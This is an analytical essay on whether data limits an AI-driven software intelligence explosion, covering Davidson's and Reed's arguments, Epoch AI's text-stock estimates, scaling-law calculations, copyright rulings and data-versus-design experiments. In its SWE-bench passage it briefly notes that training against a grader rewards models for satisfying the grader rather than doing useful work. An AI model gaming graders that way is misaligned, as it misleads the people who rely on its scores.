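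*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, responds to the argument that AI progress is limited by the need to learn from real-world use. It notes that self-driving cars took decades to develop, while some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. It says the difference is probably data efficiency, which it treats as something that can improve. It also notes that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how data-efficient a model would have to be to learn about society from them.

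This is a good answer where learning is slow because algorithms are wasteful, but not where the real-world processes being studied are slow. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that new knowledge in medicine and economic policy often requires experiments on people, which societies will not allow developers to expand quickly. No learning method can reveal in a month what a drug does over ten years. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, most people on both sides accept this limit. It would delay some of AI's effects on the world without necessarily delaying improvements in AI itself.

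### Davidson's reply

Davidson argues that a learning method which AI researchers develop inside a data centre would probably work outside it too. Davidson distinguishes the method from the networks it trains. A network that has learned chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself, uses the same method to master both. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was developed for processing text but also worked for images, audio and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, yet people can use it to study string theory.

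He also thinks AI companies have a large advantage over evolution, because they can deliberately look for transfer. A laboratory could develop a method on coding and mathematics, then try it on World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and government IT systems. It would keep what worked and test it on a few real jobs. This is his answer to the claim that an isolated laboratory lacks varied problems.

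The examples only partly support Davidson. AlphaZero had perfect simulators and an unambiguous winner, which Reed says most work lacks. Transformers worked in new fields but generally needed a great deal of data in each one. They show that a design can transfer, but are much weaker evidence that it will learn a new job from a few months of experience. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any single algorithm will be sample-efficient everywhere. They note that language models already learn efficiently from examples in a prompt, but only for some tasks. Human learning is the best evidence for Davidson's view because it shows that a general and efficient method is possible, though not how hard it is to find.

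Davidson sees four ways AI could come to learn as efficiently as humans. AI researchers could improve training from scratch, though he is unsure this alone would be enough. They could extend in-context learning, in which a model learns during a session without changing its parameters. They could use AI to turn a little real-world data into a lot of practice material. Or they could search for a completely new approach. He expects some combination of these to work.

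Patel finds it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn would discover a learning method that people have sought for most of a century. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* raises a milder doubt, that current systems seem very good at exploiting existing approaches but it is less clear that they can create new ones. But AI systems that learn poorly can still be productive researchers. Davidson dates the start of a software intelligence explosion to when a company's AI systems alone would make as much research progress as its human researchers alone. He expects AI at that point to be worse than people at learning from little data, but to compensate by being faster, more knowledgeable and more numerous. People would still do the parts of research with the least data.

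The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also expects full automation of AI research to come before AI learns on the job as efficiently as the best people. In a reply to Patel, he estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. A training run of 10^27 operations equals more than 3,000 lifetimes, so an AI that learned as much as a person from the same amount of computation would soon be vastly superhuman. Greenblatt infers that human-level efficiency will either arrive late or take much more computation than a brain uses.

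### Three hundred years of experience for each job

Davidson thinks collecting the data could be quick once AI learns about as efficiently as a person. For each job, 1,000 people would record their screens and wear cameras for four months, producing about 300 years of experience in total.

At 40 hours a week, those people would record roughly 700,000 hours. Reed guessed that learning to code without the internet would take at least 10 billion hours of data, about 15,000 times as much. The two figures assume different learners. Reed was asking about present methods, while Davidson assumes an AI that needs no more examples than a person does. Present models use at least 25,000 times as many words as a person hears by adulthood, so a ratio of 15,000 is about what one would expect. Reed and Davidson mostly disagree about whether AI research will close that gap, and much less about how many hours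 of data anyone could collect.

Even for an efficient learner, 300 years of experience in four-month pieces is different from a career, because no recording would show how a new employee worked out after two years or whether a bridge design lasted. A learner could get some of this from old files or from people further along in similar projects, but it would have fewer examples of slow outcomes than one would expect from 300 years of experience. For jobs that only one person does, Davidson expects AI to shadow that person like an apprentice, which would take longer.

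Reed told Transformer that such a plan would run into repeated delays. If every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, he thinks it would take months to collect enough data to begin, the first attempt would fail, and researchers would need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. Such delays could lengthen the takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds RL environments, says recordings of experts are likely to be too unstructured for current training methods. Davidson would reply that people learn from messy data and that AI with similar abilities could too, so this disagreement again depends on sample efficiency.

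He is less sure that organisations will agree to share their data. Even so, he guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion.

### Two costs of going beyond human knowledge

Davidson concedes that data would also be a problem earlier, while AI is improving AI research itself. One difficulty is what he calls the human-quality ceiling, roughly the best data that a company can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. A company whose data is below this ceiling can improve it by filtering out poor examples, paying for expert demonstrations or having a model rebuild existing software. Once the data reaches the ceiling, there is no better human work to copy, so AI would have to use scarce computing power to think at length and write better demonstrations than any it has seen, or devise practice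 tasks that lead to better software than any in existence.

Training can go past the ceiling set by human expertise, because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. Experts already build RL environments around tasks they couldn't do themselves, and successful attempts at those tasks give the model examples that no person could have written. Davidson also notes that data in many areas has been getting closer to the ceiling for years. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the ceiling may not matter much.

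The second problem he describes, the paradigm tax, is that new techniques have no human literature. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people wrote. If AI invents a replacement, or a better programming language, the next model will have only a few AI-written descriptions to learn from. So AI could match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on those it invents. AI could write millions of examples, but that would take work and computing power. The paradigm tax mostly disappears once AI can learn a new idea from a few papers.

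Davidson expects that data shortages would at most double the length of a software intelligence explosion. He bases this estimate on judgement rather than calculation, though he does give an argument for why progress would still accelerate.

### When a handicap stops acceleration

He argues that a company above the ceiling lacks human data for both the next step and the one after it. In his view, this makes both steps harder by the same factor, so the ratio between their lengths stays the same.

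This follows from the growth models' equation if the handicap is constant. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software efficiency shortens the next doubling by a factor of 2^(β(*r* − 1)). With *r* = 1.2 and β = 1, that factor is 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Multiplying every doubling time by 1.5 doesn't change that factor.

A handicap that grows is another matter. If data problems lengthen each doubling by 15% more than the last, they cancel the acceleration. If they grow faster than that, progress slows down. The table shows doubling times in months:

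| Effect of data problems | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| A constant 50% extra | 9.0 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| Handicap grows 10% per doubling | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Handicap grows 15% per doubling | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Handicap grows 25% per doubling | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 |

The margin depends heavily on *r*. With β still at 1, growth of about 7% per doubling cancels the acceleration at *r* = 1.1, but it takes 41% at *r* = 1.5 and 100% at *r* = 2. Below *r* = 1 there is no acceleration to cancel. Forethought's range for *r*, after allowing for limited computing power, is roughly 0.5 to 2, so data could matter a great deal or hardly at all.

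The paradigm tax probably grows at first and then levels off. Most human writing about AI is still useful after one new technique, but much less of it is after twenty. Eventually so little is still useful that further techniques add little to the tax. Suppose the handicap doubles over the first five doublings of software efficiency and then stays constant. At *r* = 1.2, this cancels the acceleration for those five doublings, so each takes six months and progress starts to accelerate only after about two and a half years. Ten doublings take 53 months instead of 35, which is within Davidson's limit of twice as long, so his own estimate is compatible with a long period without acceleration.

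A reader of the Forethought essay suggested why the handicap might grow early on. Research taste has to keep up with a moving frontier, so a researcher who needs a lot of experience to develop it will fall further behind as the frontier speeds up. On this view, acceleration may be difficult until AI learns roughly as efficiently as people do. The worry is reasonable, though AI could offset the handicap by running many more experiments and sharing the results across copies.

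The effect of the human-quality ceiling is harder to judge. Davidson leans towards a one-off slowdown, because extracting data from people and making it from scratch are quite different activities. In a footnote, he considers the alternative that data gradually becomes harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling. This difficulty would already have slowed past progress, and passing the ceiling would remove it, so *r* would rise.

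A historical *r* can also be too high, as it is for a laboratory whose supply of human data stops growing. In the previous section's illustrative example, freezing the data cut *r* from 1.25 to 0.75, which is equivalent to a handicap that grows by 32% with each doubling. That is more than twice the growth needed to cancel the acceleration in that example. But the example assumes that AI adds nothing to the data supply, which is too pessimistic for coding and mathematics, where AI can already write problems and check the answers.

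For AI research, the handicap seems more likely to rise and then level off than to grow indefinitely. The laboratory can watch its own AI researchers at work, see where they fail and make data to correct those failures. As these researchers improve, they should also get better at making that data. It is more plausible that the handicap would keep growing for skills that depend on how outside people behave, because people don't produce evidence any faster when AI research speeds up. Reed's argument is therefore more convincing about the rest of the economy than about AI research. He partly allows for this, noting that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer in coding.

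Davidson mentions a related problem that could stop the acceleration. Some new methods work better when companies train models with more computing power and more data. If progress would be half as fast without growth in training compute, he says, *r* would also halve, so an *r* of 1.2 would become 0.6. He counts this as a limit on compute because he assumes the stock of chips is fixed, although these methods also need more data.

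### How the sceptics' examples have aged

Several of the examples of weak models are poor evidence about what AI can do now. Reed mentions AI that consistently loses at tic-tac-toe, but a current coding model can write a short program that never loses and use it to play. He also says that Claude is not great at the card game Dominion. But Dominion has fixed rules and a clear winner, so an AI can practice it in simulation without limit. Claude's weakness at the game reflects what Anthropic chose to train, and is very little evidence about what an isolated laboratory could achieve.

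The SWE-bench comparison is more relevant because it tests whether automatic scores reflect useful work. Reed cited it in May 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the figure of almost half may not apply to the newest models. The problem could remain even if the figure falls, because training against a grader rewards a model for satisfying the grader. Reed, like Narayanan and Kapoor, also contrasts high scores on the bar exam with the practice of law. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is GPT-4, which is several generations old, so it illustrates the gap between exams and jobs but not how wide that gap is today.

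One of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims is clearly out of date. In April 2025, they thought AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure but appeared modest. By late 2026, METR attributed about 80% of a roughly twofold acceleration in Anthropic's model improvement to the use of AI. That is a large effect on difficult work in a real company. But the progress was on well-defined tasks, inside a laboratory that can watch its own engineers, and Reed would expect AI to improve fastest under those conditions.

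Patel used revenue as a broader test. In December 2025, he said AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude below what he would expect if models could do knowledge work as people do. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. Anthropic alone took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of about $33 billion. Wages of $30 trillion would be about 900 times that, so the gap has narrowed a lot since December. It is still far too wide to suggest that AI can do most office jobs, though prices, competition and slow adoption account for some of it.

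Patel's main example of a missing ability was learning on the job. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In his own 2026 essay, Patel still called it the next big breakthrough, but he gave more weight to the possibility that models won't need to change their parameters to learn a job. If an employee takes six months to become useful, a model with enough memory within a single session might hold all six months of experience.

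### What experiments could settle

Davidson agrees that if RL generalises badly, automating AI research may require data for most parts of a huge and varied workflow, which could significantly delay the start of any intelligence explosion. A laboratory could measure how well RL generalises by training a model on some kinds of task and counting the examples it needs to learn a quite different kind. Reed's view that progress comes one patch at a time is wrong if that count falls steadily as training becomes broader, but largely right if each new skill keeps needing about as many examples.

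The same applies to learning methods. Davidson's proposed search for a method that transfers across digital tasks would also test his argument if the final trials used real jobs and people outside the laboratory judged the results. To check whether the handicap grows, researchers could also track how much computing power and expert time each further improvement takes in areas where training data already matches the best human work.

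Hayek's point is harder to test, because it is partly about what counts as knowledge, but Narayanan and Kapoor make a related, testable prediction. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human forecasters on events such as elections, because these forecasters already do nearly as well as the randomness of the world allows. If AI beat the best teams by a wide margin, that would suggest that existing records contain more information about people's future choices than the sceptics suppose, and simulations of those choices would be more believable.

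Ho and Whitfill similarly argue, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, that the wider debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Some of the disagreement would remain even with good experiments, because the two sides use different thresholds. An AI that greatly outperforms people at AI research would meet Davidson's condition for a software intelligence explosion, but Reed would not call it a general superintelligence until it could also run a large company or design a better drone for a war.

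## Estimates of how much human writing is left to train on

Reed and Davidson argue mostly about skills that people rarely write down. Researchers can at least try to count the ordinary writing used in pretraining, and the best-known estimate is from Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gives an 80% chance that developers will come to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

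### From web pages to usable tokens

Epoch's estimate starts with Google's index, which it put at 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes, so these central figures give roughly 440 trillion tokens. Epoch's median is 510 trillion because Epoch simulated the whole range of each input. The 95% range runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, mainly because the index could hold from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages.

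Much of this text is poor training material. In one experiment that Epoch relied on, models did best when researchers kept only a tenth of the raw web text. Other filters removed much less. Epoch concluded that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text without significantly hurting performance.

The last adjustment is for training on the same text more than once, which Epoch thought could multiply the text's value by up to about five. As a rough illustration, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens leaves about 100 trillion, and counting each three times gives 300 trillion. So the headline figure probably represents about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text.

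These adjustments affect the estimate as much as the count does. In 2022, Epoch forecast that developers would be using all high-quality text by 2024. Other researchers then found that models trained on carefully filtered web pages could outperform those trained on curated collections of books and papers, so Epoch raised its estimate of high-quality text fivefold. Evidence on training repeatedly on the same text increased the estimate by another factor of two to five. The estimated stock therefore grew at least tenfold in two years, almost entirely because of better techniques.

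There is also a great deal of text outside the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion). Training on all of it would add only about a year and a half before the supply of text is fully used. They doubted that anyone could do so, because the messages are private, the quality is lower and rival companies own the platforms. Paying for new writing also looks impractical at this scale. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

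### When demand would catch up

The largest training datasets in early 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the largest datasets would reach 300 trillion tokens in just under four years, which gives 2028, Epoch's median date. Epoch averaged this projection with a second one based on the growth of training compute, and the two are similar until about 2030.

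The supply of text grows by perhaps 0% to 10% a year, so the date when AI training uses all of it depends largely on demand. If Epoch's estimate of the stock were ten times too low, that date would be only 2.6 years later.

The compute-based projection assumes that developers train compute-optimal models, meaning those with the lowest prediction error for a given amount of training compute. The models used to work out this optimum needed about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. But large models are expensive to run, because the compute needed to generate each token is roughly proportional to the model's size. A company with many users can save money by training a smaller model on more text, a practice called overtraining. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a deliberate way to get a small model that is cheap to use.

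Training takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. If a developer overtrains a model by a factor of five, using five times as many tokens per parameter with the same compute, *D* rises by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The stock of human text would then be fully used by 2027, roughly a year earlier. Overtraining by a factor of 100 raises *D* tenfold and moves the date to 2025. Meta had already overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by a factor of ten.

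### The forecast against actual training runs

The window opened almost a year ago, and no developer has disclosed a training run anywhere near 300 trillion tokens. Llama 3 used 15 trillion in 2024. Alibaba's Qwen3 used more than 35 trillion in 2025, based on the sum of the training stages in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Growth over that year was close to Epoch's trend. Another year at that rate would have produced a dataset of about 85 trillion tokens in 2026.

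Disclosed datasets have stayed far below that. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger of two models. The German-English model Soofi S used about 27 trillion (*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, 2026). Two smaller efforts with a strong Korean component used 12.5 trillion (*Motif 3*, 2026) and 8.2 trillion (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). Moonshot AI used 15.5 trillion for its first K2 model (*Kimi K2*, 2025). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company trained the successor, K2.5, on 15 trillion tokens of text and other media.

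A shortage of text may explain the plateau, but in DeepSeek's case a shortage of computing power or a preference for better data over more data seems more likely. Its corpus held more than 32 trillion tokens and its larger model trained on 33 trillion, so the model saw most of the text about once. A developer that badly needed more text could have repeated the best of it with little loss of quality. DeepSeek may also have used up all the text it considered good enough.

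DeepSeek's smaller model shows how far overtraining can go. It trained on 32 trillion tokens and uses only 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token. That is about 2,500 training tokens per active parameter, or about 113 if you count all the parameters. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from models that use every parameter for every token, so neither comparison is exact.

The leading American companies disclose much less. OpenAI ticked a box for "more than 10 trillion" tokens, and Patel's estimates for frontier models range into the hundreds of trillions. Even an exact total shows little about how much human writing was used. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked 41 releases of downloadable models. Developers met the standard for disclosing dataset size in 37 releases, but met the one for disclosing the mix of subject areas in only three. Many of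 the totals also include synthetic text, so developers are further from using up human writing than the totals suggest.

Epoch AI's September 2025 report *AI in 2030* estimates that datasets were growing 2.7-fold a year. It gives two dates before which public text could plausibly run out, 2027 in one passage and 2030 in another. The earlier date now looks too early, at least for developers that publish their figures. If DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens grew 2.7-fold a year from mid-2026, a training run would reach 100 trillion in mid-2027 and 300 trillion in the second half of 2028. So Epoch's median of 2028 is still possible, but only if datasets start growing quickly again.

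Epoch AI did not expect a shortage of data to stop scaling before 2030. It thought images, audio and video might expand the public stock tenfold or more, if they teach models enough useful skills, and that synthetic data could add more. But most languages already have too little text. A developer working in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian may have only about 100 million tokens of good web text.

### Why a larger model cannot replace missing text

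If text stops growing, a developer can still make the model bigger. Patel's figure of roughly ten for the most data this could save comes from the Chinchilla scaling law for a model's prediction error, or loss:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

With the 2022 constants, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28. The exact saving comes from a comparison between a compute-optimal model and an infinitely large one with the same loss:

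1. On a fixed compute budget, making the model 1% larger leaves 1% less data. This cuts the size term, *A*/*N*^α, by about α% and raises the data term, *B*/*D*^β, by about β%. At the optimum the two changes cancel, so α · *A*/*N*^α = β · *B*/*D*^β.
2. The size term is therefore 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. Together they come to 1.82 · *B*/*D*^β.
3. In an infinitely large model the size term disappears. If that model trains on a smaller dataset *D*₂, its loss above the fixed minimum *E* is *B*/*D*₂^β.
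4. The losses are equal when *B*/*D*₂^β = 1.82 · *B*/*D*^β. This gives *D*/*D*₂ = 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

An infinitely large model would therefore still need more than a tenth of the data. *A*, *B*, *E* and the compute budget all cancel out, so the answer is the same for small and large training runs. Finite models save less, and the savings become expensive:

| Model size, relative to compute-optimal | Reduction in data for the same loss | Training compute needed |
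| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 3.7 times less | 2.7 times more |
| 100 times | 6.0 times less | 17 times more |
| 1,000 times | 7.3 times less | 137 times more |
| Infinite | 8.5 times less | Infinite |

If a developer has a fixed dataset, making the model larger can improve it at most as much as a compute-optimal run on 8.5 times more data, which would take about 50 times the compute. Villalobos and colleagues similarly estimate that the benefit is equivalent to up to about 100 times more compute. That could cover several years of growth before progress from size alone levels off.

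In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the 2022 formula fitted them badly. DeepMind's researchers had rounded its constants too much, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values are 0.35 for α and 0.37 for β, which lower the maximum saving from 8.5 to 7.1.

The correction matters more for the estimated value of additional text. Halving the data term takes about 12 times as much data with the old β, but 6.7 times as much with the new one. More text therefore helps more than the original constants implied, and a shortage would hold back models more.

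All of this holds only for the kind of model used in the experiments, transformers that predict the next token and see each piece of text once. The original runs used at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, so current frontier models are well outside the tested range. The formula also assumes that model size and data contribute separately. A different kind of learner could have different constants or need a different formula. For example, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) treats the law as one for next-token models and studies diffusion models, which generate text differently.

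### What another pass over the same text is worth

Repeating text is easier than finding more, and the first few repeats work well. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In one comparison, a model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. They fitted this formula:

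effective data = *U* + *U* · *R** · (1 − e^(−*R*/*R**))

*U* is the amount of unique text, *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass, and *R** is about 15. By this formula, 16 passes over the same text are worth about as much as one pass over 10.5 times as much fresh text, and no number of passes is worth more than one pass over 16 times as much.

Newer experiments give lower estimates of the value of repeated text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared training runs on repeated text with measured results on fresh text instead of relying on a fitted formula. Their models were small, with at most 2 billion parameters.

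| Passes | Worth in fresh passes, 2023 formula | Worth in fresh passes, 2026 measurements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 to 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 2.8 to 3.4 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 1 or less, up to about 5.6 |

The range for eight passes is wide because the value of repeated data depends on the number of training tokens per parameter. At 5 tokens per parameter, the seven repeats add nothing or do harm. At 300, each repeated token is worth about 0.65 of a fresh one. The average value of a repeated token falls to half that of a fresh one after four or five passes in lightly trained models and about ten in heavily trained ones. At that point, the whole run is worth roughly 2.5 to 5.5 fresh passes, so Epoch's allowance for repetition still looks about right.

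Repetition can also make a model worse, which the 2023 formula does not allow for. About a quarter of the runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss. Larger models got worse after fewer passes. On 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

A developer cannot overcome the limits of a fixed supply of text by increasing model size and repetition together. In the fitted model, the lowest loss from 1 billion unique tokens came at 297 million parameters and 5.6 passes through the data, and any further compute raised the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues also saw loss rise in some runs, but expected that regularisation (techniques that discourage a model from memorising its training data) could prevent it. The limit may therefore depend partly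 on how the model is trained.

It may also be a long way off. Applying the same ratios to 100 trillion unique tokens gives a model with about 30 trillion parameters and a training run of about 10^29 operations. Training DeepSeek's larger model took about 10^25 operations, counting only active parameters. The extrapolation covers a factor of 100,000 in data and deserves little confidence, but the result is close to the 5 × 10^28 operations at which Epoch expected full use of the available text. A developer that overtrains small models would run short of text with much less compute.

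Developers have other ways to get more out of a limited supply of text. Muennighoff's team found that mixing in Python code could double the effective amount of data, even on tests of ordinary language. Chai and Xiong got better results by spreading repeats through training than by repeating the same block several times in a row.

### Permission to use the text

Epoch counted text that exists on the public web, but website owners increasingly object to its use. They can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to stay away. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, audited 14,000 web domains for *Consent in Crisis* (2024). It found that within a year, such requests had come to cover about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used public dataset, and 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Websites' terms of service restricted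 crawling for 45% of C4. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

If these restrictions removed 45% of the whole stock, Epoch's date for full use would move forward by only about eight months, assuming demand grows 2.4-fold a year. Crawlers can also ignore robots.txt, and blocking them does not remove copies that developers already hold. The greater loss is in quality and coverage, because the best-maintained sites are more likely to object and old copies contain nothing about recent events.

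Developers can also pay for access to text. Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Google had negotiated licensing deals with platforms and publishers. Such deals can provide archives and a steady supply of new articles, but nobody has licensed anything close to the whole web.

American courts have so far put more weight on how companies obtained books than on the training itself. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that fair use, a legal exception to copyright, covered Anthropic's training on books and its scanning of printed books it had bought, but not its keeping of a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

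Two days after that ruling, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the authors who sued presented too little evidence that Meta's models would harm the market for their books. The judge thought training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Neither decision binds other courts. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them.

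A general duty to pay could cost developers far more than any settlement so far. If an average book has 100,000 words, Anthropic's settlement covered about 67 billion tokens. At the same rate, 10 trillion tokens would cost around $225 billion, 25 times what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. But a settlement over piracy is a poor guide to the price of a licence, and under the California ruling a developer can still buy a printed copy, scan it and train on it.

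## Experiments that separate better data from better model design

A developer that cannot get more text can still choose better text. In an experiment published through the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, Patel and Han found that between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of 12.0, while better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7.

Most estimates of software progress combine the gains from better data and better model design, often under the name "algorithmic progress". The distinction matters for a laboratory working alone because new designs come from research, which AI might take over, while better data might also come from research or might have to come from people outside the laboratory.

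### Old and new recipes on old and new text

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han picked one published model recipe and one public text collection. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with changes that include the layout of the network and the procedure for adjusting its parameters. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on much broader web scrapes and uses much more sophisticated filtering. Modern filters may use a trained classifier to predict which pages will improve a model.

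They trained models on combinations of the two at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 operations. At each budget they tried several model sizes and used the best one. They kept the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) the same throughout. Prediction error can't be compared across collections, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

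Patel and Han say that data gave 3.24 times as much gain as model design, based on a 12.0-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from model design. But the two gains multiply together, so it is fairer to compare their logarithms. The base-10 logarithms are 1.08 for data and 0.57 for model design, so data supplied about two thirds of the combined gain.

This gain probably comes from the data's quality and choice of topics rather than its quantity. A training run of 10^19 operations needs only about 6 billion tokens by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, and even OpenWebText contains more than that.

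### A missing factor of three

If the two gains were fully independent, they would multiply to about 44. But when Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and text directly with the 2025 recipe and text, they measured a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. They note that they didn't get this figure by multiplying the separate gains, but they don't explain the difference.

Random error is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the joint gain and the product of the separate gains. The joint gain is between 11 and 20 within one standard deviation, while multiplying the low ends of the two separate ranges gives 26. However, the authors think the uncertainty about the model recipes is larger than their error bars show, because they could tune only a few settings.

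The difference affects how much credit data should get. Suppose the separate gains are both measured from the 2019 starting point. Then whichever improvement comes second is worth much less than it would be alone:

| Order of improvements | First gain | Second gain | Data's share of the 15-fold total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data, then model design | 12.0 | 1.2 | 92% |
| Model design, then data | 3.7 | 4.0 | 52% |

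If each separate gain were measured with the other ingredient already at its 2025 level, the shares would be the same but the orders would swap. On these figures, data therefore supplied at least half of the joint gain, but the experiment can't support a figure as precise as "two thirds".

Patel and Han also report that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and text at about 3 × 10^18 operations. The sum of a recipe effect and a text effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a newer recipe adds roughly the same number of points whatever text is used.

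The score gains from better data and a better recipe can add up even though the compute savings don't multiply. Suppose better data adds four points and a better recipe adds two. A developer who only wants to match the old score can cut compute until the score has dropped by all six points. If the score falls faster as compute shrinks, giving up the last two points saves much less compute than giving up the first two. The combined saving is then smaller than the product of the separate savings.

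The 88% figure is also a fairly loose test. Each of the 49 combinations had only one training run, so the remaining 12% combines real interactions with random variation between runs. The compute multipliers use at least three runs per point. The joint gain compares only two corners of the grid, so a poor fit there might barely lower the overall figure.

### Small models and easy questions

Training DeepSeek's larger 2026 model took about a million times more compute than the largest runs in this experiment. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less at that scale, because a large model has enough capacity for both mediocre and good text. Frontier developers also train on so much text that they would have to repeat a heavily filtered collection dozens of times, which could hurt the model more than the filtering helps.

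The experiment probably also undervalues model design. Many innovations made larger training runs possible by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and small runs benefit little from this. The authors therefore warn against concluding that most model research during these years was unimportant.

Dataset size has the opposite effect. Training on 10 trillion tokens, the minimum for GPT-6 Astra, would take more than 1,100 passes over OpenWebText, far beyond the point where repetition stops helping. OpenWebText would therefore be much worse for training frontier models than these small runs suggest. It isn't clear whether data's share of the improvement would rise or fall with scale.

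The results also depend on the choice of test, because "better data" in this experiment partly means data that resembles the test. The Pile, a later collection that includes medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary debates, did worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The ranking might well be different on a coding test.

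### Designs that pay off only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, examines model design as a source of past gains. It compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time. Anson Ho of Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, the total efficiency gain was more than 20,000-fold.

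Most of that gain came from the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction, which gave models more training text for their size. Both changes help more as training compute grows. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, notes that five other improvements in Gundlach's study together gave less than a 1.5-fold gain. He guesses that everything else in the core learning algorithm since 2018 adds up to less than a tenfold gain.

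Patel and Han's 3.7 fits these findings well. GPT-2 was already a transformer, and even their 2019 recipe benefited from the Chinchilla correction because they chose the best model size for every recipe. Their comparison therefore leaves out the two largest changes that Gundlach's team found and mostly measures the small ones. If it had started with LSTMs, model design would have looked much more important.

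The extrapolation is uncertain because Gundlach's experiments went no higher than 10^18 operations, five orders of magnitude below the scale of the headline figure, and the team took its estimate for data from other studies. The work also covers only 2012 to 2023, before most reasoning models. But if the extrapolation is right, some of the apparently steady invention is the growing benefit of a few old inventions as companies buy more chips.

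That payoff would stop growing in a software intelligence explosion. Davidson, who had already raised this problem, argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the effect is small. He guesses that companies compare each new model with the previous year's methods, so only one year's growth in compute inflates the result.

In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old methods would need 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the gain appears to be about 3.3-fold. If the company instead tests both sets of methods at the 2025 budget, the gain is 2.5-fold. The logarithm of the gain is then almost a quarter smaller, which would lower an *r* of 1.2 to about 0.9. Even a fairly small correction could therefore matter near the threshold.

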